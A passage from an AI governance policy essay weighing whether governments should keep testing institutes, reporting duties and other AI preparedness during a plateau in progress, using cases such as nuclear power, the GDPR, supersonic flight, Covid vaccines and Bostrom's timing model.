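Some critics fear the state more than the companies, because a government that builds up the ability to regulate AI may use it too soon or for the wrong ends. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators hammers and watching them "hallucinate nails". They also take seriously the danger that a government will use its control over AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents.

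Winter and Bullock's example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. To them, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The actions taken or threatened included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. They point out that a government might need to do these things in a real emergency, so nobody can design the powers to be useful only to honest officials.

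Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is more dangerous. They discuss a forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner that the American government will suddenly grasp how powerful AI has become and take over its development in a project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. They doubt the timing, but think a government with good information and qualified staff would have milder options and be less likely to seize control in a panic.

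The Patriot Act offers some support for this. Congress passed it less than seven weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and it greatly expanded surveillance. Some of its powers were supposed to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them, and the best-known one didn't lapse until 2020. The example shows that frightened legislators can write sweeping laws that last. It doesn't show that better preparation would have led to a milder law, since the United States already had large intelligence agencies in 2001.

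Wei and colleagues' interviews provide more direct evidence, though from only one person. A former congressional staffer said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. But the remark comes from a discussion of experts whose salaries the industry pays, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether their moderation reflects good judgement or their funders' interests. Experts paid by the government would not raise that doubt.

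The reply is a good argument for keeping knowledge and staff through a plateau, but not for keeping every legal power, because a government can be well informed without being able to stop a company from training a model. Winter and Bullock, who propose no wider emergency powers, also want elected politicians to oversee the agencies closely. Amodei, who does want a power to block models, would limit it to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism. Such limits would matter especially in a plateau, when officials would have few legitimate reasons to use the power and might use it for illegitimate ones.

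### Which measures are most open to capture?

| Measure | How companies could turn it to their advantage | What happens if legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Little opportunity | It continues |
| Reporting duties | Limit the questions to what they already publish | They continue |
| Testing institute | Supply the staff, methods and access it depends on | Its funding runs out |
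| Independent audits | Influence who may act as an auditor and what counts as a pass | They continue |
| Licensing or power to block training | Shape standards that rivals can't afford to meet | It continues, and licence holders defend it |
| Moratorium on new frontier models | Keep their lead over developers who haven't caught up | It continues |
| Ban on state AI laws | Avoid oversight altogether | It continues until it expires |

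Licensing is the most vulnerable to capture by the firms it regulates because every step of Stigler's process applies to it. Compliance is expensive, officials need a lot of technical help to judge an application, and a company that has paid for a licence will want its competitors to pay too. A moratorium doesn't require experts to judge individual models, but it protects whichever companies are ahead when it starts.

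Testing institutes have a different weakness, which comes from whom they hire. Winter and Bullock mention that two British governments have made hiring researchers from frontier laboratories a performance target for the AI Security Institute. The institute needs such people, but some may hope to return to the companies they test. Wei and colleagues recommend remedies that include more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and stricter transparency and ethics rules. Several of these are capacity measures themselves, so cutting them during a plateau could make the remaining regulation easier to capture.

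A small institute seems unlikely to do enough lasting harm through capture to justify closing it. To do an average of $100 million of such harm a year, America's CAISI would need, for example, a 10% chance each year of causing a rule that served AI firms and cost the public $1 billion in total. CAISI can't issue binding rules, so legislators would first have to base something like a licensing system on its tests. They could refuse to do that and still keep the institute.

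## Is lost innovation as hard to recover as lost safety?

Preparedness may also do lasting harm (K in the test) when its rules delay or prevent inventions. This harm is easy to overlook, because someone who dies for lack of a delayed medicine rarely knows that the medicine was possible.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who argues for "permissionless innovation", sets out the critics' case in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He wants governments to let people try new technologies by default and to deal with most harms as they appear. His main argument is that engineers learn by building a product, seeing how it fails and fixing it, which makes later versions cheaper and safer. A rule that forbids the product until its maker proves it safe stops that process, so society loses the later versions along with the first. Thierer adds that governments seldom revise old rules, citing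 a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that American agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations.

A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies similar reasoning to state AI laws. In the short run, a rule costs what the state spends to administer it, plus the output that businesses give up. In the long run, the loss is the products that never appear. The paper argues that rules on AI models are more dangerous than rules on particular kinds of content, because so many products depend on the same models.

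Thierer accepts strict precaution in some cases, such as autonomous weapons. He would reserve it for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", or a direct threat to life. He doesn't say how many of these conditions a harm must meet. That matters during a plateau, when an AI catastrophe would still be irreversible but would seem neither immediate nor highly probable.

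### Delay and permanent loss

The cost of a rule depends on whether it delays an invention or prevents it. Suppose an invention would be worth $100 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, delaying it by a year would cost about $100 billion, while losing it for good would cost about $3.3 trillion.

In the worked example, another year of preparedness stops being worthwhile once K exceeds $8 billion. A one-month delay to this invention would reach that figure, and so would a 1 in 400 chance of losing it for good. Critics therefore need to show only that preparedness has a modest chance of slowing something valuable, not that it will end AI innovation.

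Even a temporary delay can do permanent harm. If a medicine that saves 10,000 lives a year arrives five years late, about 50,000 people die who would have lived. Lost income is different, because a society that becomes rich five years late can still become just as rich.

### Nuclear power, phone apps and supersonic flight

Critics often use nuclear power as an example. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who says that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. The cost figures for nuclear power fit this description. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that construction costs, excluding interest, were nearly three times as high for American reactors begun in 1972 as for those begun in 1967. Costs rose further after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. For more than 30 years, utilities finished no reactor ordered after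 1974.

The researcher Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015, by replacing coal and gas, if it had kept spreading and getting cheaper worldwide at its early pace. This upper estimate assumes that early trends would have continued for decades. Regulation explains only part of the slowdown. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules accounted for only some of the increase.

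The industry also lost skills. When Georgia's utilities added two reactors to the Vogtle plant, few American companies or workers had recent experience with such projects. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. The knowledge survived elsewhere. France kept building reactors through the 1980s, and Lovering and colleagues found that costs in South Korea fell. Mistaken American restrictions on AI would probably also leave other countries free to continue, but a worldwide ban would not.

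The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison because it affected software. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps then fell by half. The researchers used these figures to model the market in the long run and estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

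Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the fall in new apps probably did more damage. Nobody can tell beforehand which app will succeed. If one in 10,000 becomes a great success, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of successes. The study doesn't value the privacy that Europeans gained, so it can't show whether the law was a mistake. It does show how much damage a rule can do when it applies to a very large number of small developers. A reporting duty for a handful of frontier companies could not directly cause this kind of loss, though it might if it affected everyone who builds on their models.

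Supersonic flight shows how long a restriction can last. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of sonic booms. President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban in June 2025, 52 years later. Supersonic airliners also faced other obstacles. Congress had already stopped paying for an American one in 1971, and Concorde, its European rival, used so much fuel that few airlines wanted it even for flights over the ocean.

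The ban's design also did harm. It limited speed when the problem was noise, so a manufacturer still couldn't have flown a quieter supersonic aircraft over land. In January 2025 the American company Boom broke the sound barrier with a test aircraft and said that no boom was audible on the ground. A noise limit would have given companies a reason to attempt this decades earlier. A moratorium on AI models above a certain size would repeat the mistake, since a developer would gain nothing by making a large model safe. An if-then rule based on dangerous abilities would avoid this.

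Critics often prefer liability to advance restrictions, but liability can also deter inventors. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Replacing AI rules with liability would therefore not necessarily increase innovation.

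### Bostrom's case against long delays

If advanced AI could cure most diseases, a delay could lead to far more deaths than any of these cases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk people now alive should accept to get superintelligence sooner. He compares developing it to having dangerous surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will eventually die.

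He assumes that superintelligence could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The average person's remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it still increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If remaining life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

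This compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's fuller model, people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, but about 2.5% of them die each year from other causes. If the risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the yearly reduction starts at slightly more than two points and then shrinks, so the best delay is eight months.

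A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. Discounting, or giving less weight to years of life further in the future, can also justify one. The table gives the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk starts at 50%.

| How people value future life | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | Research removes 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years |
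| Discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 55.7 years | 12.5 years |
| Discounted at 3%, with life after the launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| The same, but extra years matter less the longer one lives | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, while the risk of dying at launch is near. If life would also be much better after launch, the best delay shortens again because waiting postpones that improvement. When research is slow, these assumptions change the answer from launching immediately to waiting more than half a century.

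Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations, though in earlier work, which he mentions in a footnote, he found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. In his model, if the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is eight months when only people now alive count. Assuming that delay does future people no harm, it grows to about seven years if all future generations together count for as much as the people now alive, and to about 56 years if they count for a hundred times as much.

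In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this omission and others. He thinks most people would turn down a thousand-year life if it required accepting even a small risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, so a calculation that counts only length and quality of life misrepresents what they want. He also wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

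Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by its reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality, since they also faced certain death. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are only one part of ethics, though one that deserves separate study, and that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. One critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would regard human extinction as a catastrophe even if everyone now alive could live out a happy life.

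Bostrom's argument is much stronger against moratoriums than against testing institutes. In a version of the model where nobody knows how dangerous the system is, he compares decisions made with and without safety tests. Testing improves the expected result in all eight scenarios. In one of them it also reduces the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because a system that keeps passing its tests can go into use sooner. The benefit depends on decision-makers acting on the results.

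Bostrom also thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built the dangerous system but before they release it widely, when researchers can study it. He recommends moving quickly until then. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. He also warns that a temporary moratorium could gradually become permanent, especially if a strictly enforced worldwide agreement left nowhere for development to continue.

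During a true plateau, nobody has a superintelligence to launch, so keeping a testing institute open doesn't delay the benefits Bostrom describes unless it somehow slows the research that would end the plateau. Banning that research, however, would delay all those benefits.

### When both mistakes are irreversible

Climate economists have studied a similar choice. In the 1990s, Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck asked how quickly governments should cut emissions while scientists were still learning how much damage warming would do. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to act early. But a country that closes a coal plant and builds something else can't recover the money if warming turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. Pindyck showed that these two effects push in opposite directions, so a government can't decide which way to err just from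 knowing that climate damage is irreversible.

In Kolstad's model, irreversible investment often mattered more than irreversible emissions. A country that has emitted too much can usually make up for it by emitting less later, as long as its emissions don't need to go below zero. This reasoning applies poorly to an AI catastrophe, because nobody can make up for extinction by being more careful afterwards. It applies better to the costs of a testing institute. A government can close the institute next year and save the rest of the money, so keeping it open for now commits the government to very little. By contrast, a licensing system that drives developers out of business does harm that the government can't undo by repealing it.

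Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this kind of reasoning to AI adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector decides when to switch to a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Some sectors that switch will be unable to go back. As long as no disaster happens, people gradually become more confident that none will, so it is better to let the safest sectors switch first.

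In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster happens after 20 years on average. The damage in an affected sector is between one and five times its output, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%. If output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology and 2% with the old one, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

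Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so fast growth makes a disaster worse. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far ahead. The same reasoning suggests that businesses could adopt AI faster during a plateau, because the models they use aren't becoming more dangerous.

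In the model, people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans disputes this assumption and argues that some harms appear only when many people use a product. For example, a school can't discover from laboratory tests how AI affects its pupils' motivation. If learning requires use, regulators learn much less by waiting.

The option to withdraw a technology can make it worth trying. Suppose a technology brings $1 billion of benefit a year, but has a 30% chance of also doing $5 billion of damage a year. Using it for one year has an expected value of minus $0.5 billion, so a government that ignored learning would forbid it. But a year of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. If the government can then withdraw it, the second year is worth $0.7 billion on average, because people keep using the technology only if it is safe. The two years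 together are then worth $0.2 billion. If nobody can withdraw the technology, they are worth minus $1 billion.

Whether early use is wise therefore depends largely on whether people can undo it. Gans finds that limited use can be worthwhile even when people can't undo it, if a government is only slightly pessimistic. In the example, with a 22% chance of harm, the best choice would be to adopt the technology to about 44% of its full extent in the first year. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, and leave the question to later work.

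Gans's argument is strong for ordinary products but weak for the dangers that preparedness is mainly about. A hospital can stop using an unreliable model, but nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once people have downloaded them, and a large enough disaster leaves no later chance to apply the lesson. Gans also sees value in better laboratory tests, which are a testing institute's work and let regulators learn without exposing the public. In another paper, Gans finds that remedies after the harm, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations, though liability remains a weak remedy for catastrophes.

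*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm to others. A speed limit caps how far the company may scale at any time, and changes as evidence arrives. The paper shows that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows, and that it is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

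Such a limit would restrict companies little during a plateau if it applied only to increases in capability, because they would be far below it. It would begin to matter when progress resumed. But the government would need to keep its experts in the meantime, because somebody has to gather the evidence and change the limit. The model also depends on a regulator that serves the public, and one captured by the industry might set the limit to suit the leading companies.

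### What different measures cost innovators

Current US laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information. California and New York place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their safety policies and report dangerous incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires them to ask permission before releasing a model.

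The US Commerce Department expected the abandoned federal reporting rule to take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million a year. The state laws require different information, so complying with them could cost several times more, but even that would be tiny for companies of this size. The indirect effects are harder to estimate. For instance, lawyers may make a company too cautious about what it publishes, and engineers may work on documents when their time would be better spent on safety.

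Illinois goes further with a law that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If an audit cost $5 million a year, as supposed earlier, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on the audit.

Rules on AI applications affect far more businesses. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that for a high-risk system worth €170,000, such as software for choosing job applicants, the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A company without a quality management system might have to spend up to €330,000 to set one up, which a small supplier could be unable to afford. The Cato Institute reports that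 dozens of small businesses in Colorado complained about a similar state law, and that the governor who signed it shared their concerns.

Licensing costs even more, as nuclear power shows. The American company NuScale spent about $500 million preparing its application for approval of a small reactor design. A leading AI company could afford that, since a single training run may cost more, but most of its potential competitors could not. Even for the leading companies, the delay might cost more than the paperwork. If a rule delayed inventions worth $100 billion a year by 60 to 90 days, the wait Amodei proposes, the cost would be $16 billion to $25 billion. That is at least twice the $8 billion limit on K in the worked example.

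Those billions would be at stake only while models were improving. In a true plateau, a company gains little by releasing its next model, so it loses little if a rule makes it wait. The main exception is a rule that stops researchers from trying the new approach that would end the plateau. Rules on applications would remain as costly as before, because hospitals, schools and manufacturers would still be finding new uses for existing models. Those rules might even cost more, since new uses would then be the main source of progress.

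| Measure | Who bears the cost | Likely loss of innovation while models improve | Likely loss in a true plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute with voluntary tests | Mostly taxpayers | Very small | Very small |
| Disclosure and incident reports | A few large developers | Small | Small |
| Annual independent audits | A few large developers | Small, unless the law also covers start-ups | Small |
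| Rules on high-risk applications | Many businesses, large and small | Large if the rules are badly designed | As large, or larger |
| Licensing of frontier models | Developers and everyone waiting for their products | Large | Small, unless it blocks new approaches |
| Moratorium on frontier models | Everyone who would benefit from better models | Very large | Small at first, but very large if it keeps the plateau from ending |

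A government that believes AI progress has plateaued could therefore relax badly designed rules on applications while keeping its testing institute and reporting duties. It should be more careful about assuming that a moratorium sacrifices little, because if the moratorium itself is preventing progress, the resulting plateau will seem to support that assumption.

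## Could preparedness be rebuilt in time once progress resumed?

A testing institute costs innovators little during a plateau, but taxpayers still pay for it. A government could save that money by closing the institute and opening a new one when AI starts improving again. In the worked example, closing it is the better choice if rebuilding would recover more than 80% of the benefit of staying prepared. How much rebuilding would recover depends on the rebuild time and the warning time. Rebuild time is how long the government needs to restore what it has dismantled. Warning time is the interval between the first recognised sign of renewed progress and the moment the government needs its preparedness back.

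### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that most work on AI risk should wait. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says people will understand the problem better later and will have more to spend on it if they save their resources now. He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to set up a field of research on nuclear war. When engineers look for failures that haven't happened yet, they usually have a concrete design and ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst.

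Hanson allows for one main exception, which he calls "foom". In a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes a small team whose AI system improves so much, within hours to months, that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Law, competition and politics, which normally keep powerful organisations in check, would have no time to work. Anyone who expects this has to prepare in advance, starting now, because nobody knows when it would happen.

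Hanson thinks "foom", a sudden leap in AI, is unlikely because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it arrives in a single unforeseeable leap, there is a 0.5% chance that it arrives next year, and Hanson agrees that this would be worth preparing for. If it requires a long series of small steps, it will take 200 years, give or take 20, and people will see it coming.

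In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and later progress has made that forecast very hard to defend. But his reasoning about timing still applies to a plateau. If progress would resume gradually, a government can wait until then to prepare. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to his later post, calls the speed of takeoff "a huge crux".

Even Hanson says that when it is too early to work on a problem, some people who know the subject well enough to judge should keep checking whether the time has come. He suggests a dozen people, or perhaps a hundred, and a system for tracking progress. A government that took his advice during a plateau would keep a small monitoring team.

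Another reply, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, argues that waiting can be dangerous even without foom (an AI's very rapid self-improvement). Controls probably make an AI system more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems lack them, developers who add controls later may never catch up. In the comments, a defender of waiting concedes that it is safe only if there is enough warning and resources can be moved to the problem fast enough.

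Other commenters doubt that resources can move that fast. One guesses, from experience with software projects, that output grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, a project that takes ten people two years would need 10,000 people to finish in six months. Another replies that when a problem needs a single breakthrough, separate teams can each try for it, and if each team's chance is small, ten teams are nearly ten times as likely to succeed as one. In that case, more money speeds up the search but can't guarantee when it will succeed.

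Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that people see distant threats only vaguely. Research on a specific danger decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it may address the wrong danger, or someone may solve the problem anyway with better tools. But some work is more valuable when done early. Changing direction is easier before a large effort is under way, people who learn skills early can use them for longer, and an hour spent recruiting others may bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to proceed in stages, each depending on the one before. Ord is least sure about this last reason, since the business examples he knows of suggest a head start of only a couple of years.

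Ord's argument, applied to a plateau, suggests that detailed rules for systems nobody has built can wait, while trained testers are useful whatever those systems turn out to be. But he counts a skill or an organisation as a lasting improvement only if it needs little upkeep, and a testing institute has to pay salaries every year. His argument therefore supports building such an institute early more strongly than funding it through a very long plateau.

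### How long does rebuilding take?

Britain built a government body for testing AI from almost nothing in about seven months. In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce and gave it £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. He later wrote that its host department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher at the time. By November the taskforce had hired a research team, secured time on a national supercomputer and become a permanent institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

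Useful results took longer. The institute published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement, and they covered models already on the market. In November 2024, 19 months after the announcement, the institute and its American counterpart published results from their first joint tests run before a model's release.

The taskforce also had unusual advantages. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, backed it personally, and it could work with outside groups that already knew how to test models, such as ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR. A government rebuilding after a plateau would have the old institute's methods on file, an advantage the taskforce lacked. But it would have to compete with AI companies for staff at the start of a new boom, and nonprofits like METR might also have shrunk during the plateau.

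Other parts of preparedness have very different rebuild times. The table gives the nearest precedent for each.

| What the government needs | Precedent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | The Patriot Act, after the attacks of September 2001 | Under 7 weeks |
| Reports from companies, under an existing legal power | The American executive order of October 2023 | About 3 months |
| Staff with access to secret information | A typical American top secret clearance in 2024 | About 8 months |
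| A testing institute | Britain, from announcement to published tests | 13 to 19 months |
| A state law | California, from its first frontier AI bill in February 2024 to a law in force | 23 months |
| A comprehensive law | The EU's AI Act | Over 3 years |
| A new safety technique | Training models on human preferences, from the main 2017 paper to ChatGPT | Over 5 years |

A government can take many of these steps at once, so the total time is closer to that of the longest step than to the sum of them all. But some steps have to wait for others. An institute can't apply for a clearance before it has found someone to hire, and it can't test an unreleased model until the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to allow it.

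The reporting order was quick because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. Without an existing power like this, the government would have needed new legislation or the companies' consent. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* says that the AI Act will be hard to amend, so a law that takes three years to pass may also be slow to correct.

Protecting models from theft probably takes the longest. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* that no developer could yet reliably keep out the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would require new research and help from national security agencies. A company that relaxed its security during a plateau could strengthen its passwords within days but couldn't redesign its data centres that quickly.

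### Fast responses and the work behind them

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is the usual example of a government catching up in an emergency. It began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. Money explains part of the difference, because the government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. (Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no development money from the programme but had an advance order worth almost $2 billion.)

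The scientific work had begun much earlier. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a crucial step in making messenger RNA safe in 2005. Researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had learned how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines imitate. Moderna could therefore design its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The legal tools were also already in place. By 2004 Congress had created the power to authorise medical products in an emergency, and in 2005 it protected their makers from lawsuits.

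Governments had let other parts of their pandemic preparedness decay. According to the nonprofit Trust for America's Health, the main federal grant for state and local health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2020. The federal government distributed about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. By early 2020 the stockpile held around 12 million, though officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion.

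California is the closest parallel to winding down preparedness too early. After a bird flu scare in 2006, the state spent about $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying for their upkeep to save at most $5.8 million a year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in March 2020. That April it agreed to pay a single company almost $1 billion for masks. The old stockpile would have met only part of that demand, and California had enough ventilators to lend 500 to other states. Still, the state saved at most about $52 million over nine years, which was small compared with the cost of buying in an emergency.

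Funding quickly expanded vaccine factories and clinical trials in 2020, but it could not have replaced the 15 years of research the vaccines depended on. An AI programme would probably face the same limit. A government can rent computing power within weeks if it pays enough, but it couldn't recover the years lost if researchers stopped studying how to control advanced systems during a plateau.

### How much warning would there be?

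The period after GPT-4's release, when frontier AI progress seemed to stall until reasoning models arrived, gives a rough idea of warning time. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had told the company's board about a promising discovery called Q*, which later reports linked to reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons.

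Someone who first noticed the change when OpenAI released its reasoning models in September 2024 had about eight months before Anthropic, a leading company, thought it necessary to tighten its safeguards. Someone who understood Q* in November 2023 had 18 months. Britain took 13 months to publish tests and 19 to publish tests of an unreleased model, so a government that started from nothing in September 2024 and moved at the same pace would have been late on either measure. This is only one case, and no catastrophe followed, so a government may have had more time than Anthropic's decision suggests.

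Recent figures from OpenAI also show how much can change in a few months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
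|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success roughly tripled in seven months. By simple extrapolation, if they kept growing at the same rates, agents would finish 80% of both kinds of task by about September 2027. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give the agents to do, so the figures don't measure ability alone. But if progress resumed at this pace after a plateau, a government that reacted to the October figures would have less than a year before agents could do most of a researcher's half-day tasks.

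Governments may also be late to notice that progress has resumed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months outsiders could see only weaker models. A company that uses a new model for its own research may have even more reason to keep it private. Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories publish indicators of how much AI speeds up AI development, but it gave no date for its next update. Requiring companies to report unreleased models could add several months of warning, so this requirement should be one of the last measures a government drops.

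### What accumulates during a plateau

An overhang could shorten the warning further. In Leicht's example, if today's language models had appeared when computing power was 100 times as cost-effective, companies could have made them much larger straight away, and legislators would have had far less time to react.

But a hundredfold improvement would require a long plateau. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 35% a year, close to the recent trend, it grows about 4.5-fold in five years and takes 15 years to grow 100-fold. The Centre for Future Generations cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold every year since 2010, mostly because companies have spent more. On those figures, the fall in chip prices during a five-year plateau would by itself allow only about one year's worth of normal growth in training compute.

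Chips that companies already own could matter more. During a plateau, AI companies would use most of them to serve customers. If a company normally trained its largest model on a tenth of its chips, it could switch to using nearly all of them as soon as a new method made that worthwhile. With five years of cheaper hardware as well, its largest training run could suddenly grow about 45-fold, an increase that would normally take two and a half years. The size of this jump depends on why the plateau happened. If researchers had run out of ideas while AI products still sold well, companies would keep buying chips. If investors had lost interest, companies might have built few new data centres and would need time to build more when funding returned.

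Leicht also describes an adoption overhang. The weaknesses of early language models did little damage because few people relied on them, and businesses were only beginning to adopt them widely nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. After a plateau, hospitals, banks and software companies would already have AI built into their systems, and a supplier could replace the model overnight. Any dangerous flaw would reach everyone before a small group of early users had found it.

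AI could also speed up the recovery. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human staff work. Researchers would still have those agents during a plateau, and could put them to work on a promising new approach as soon as they found one. The Centre for Future Generations thinks such automation could compress years of progress into months. This is a much milder version of Hanson's exception, because it doesn't require a single team to overtake the world, but a government that takes 19 months to rebuild its preparedness would still be too late.

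A plateau also has some advantages. People would learn how existing systems fail, and security specialists would have time to fix software that AI can attack. How much this helps later depends on whether the next systems work similarly. Leicht points out that deep learning made AI decisions much harder to inspect than those of earlier, simpler programs, but it also made some older fears about relentlessly goal-driven machines less relevant.

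### Would anyone believe the warning?

Warning time is of little use if nobody acts on the warning. Hanson worries that people will stop listening to concerns about AI, much as they dismiss enthusiasts who have said for 50 years that the time for space colonies has come. He says an engineer loses credibility if she predicts that a pipe will break soon and it holds, but not if she says only that it could break and that someone ought to fix it. Advocates could apply this distinction to their own warnings about AI.

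In a well-known case from AI, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have since cited the episode as an example of hype.

Tornado warnings provide better evidence, because there are thousands of them. In the United States, about three in four have been false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with different rates of recent false alarms. After adjusting for each storm's strength and how many people lived in its path, they found that where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. This is probably because people in counties with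 more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, as a 2015 survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found.

False tornado alarms do damage, but most people still respond to the next warning. Legislators may behave differently from households, since they hear few warnings about AI, often from people with an interest in the outcome. Forecasters can't eliminate false alarms without missing more tornadoes. Similarly, a government that demands near-certainty before it reacts to signs of renewed AI progress will respond to fewer false alarms but lose some of its warning time.

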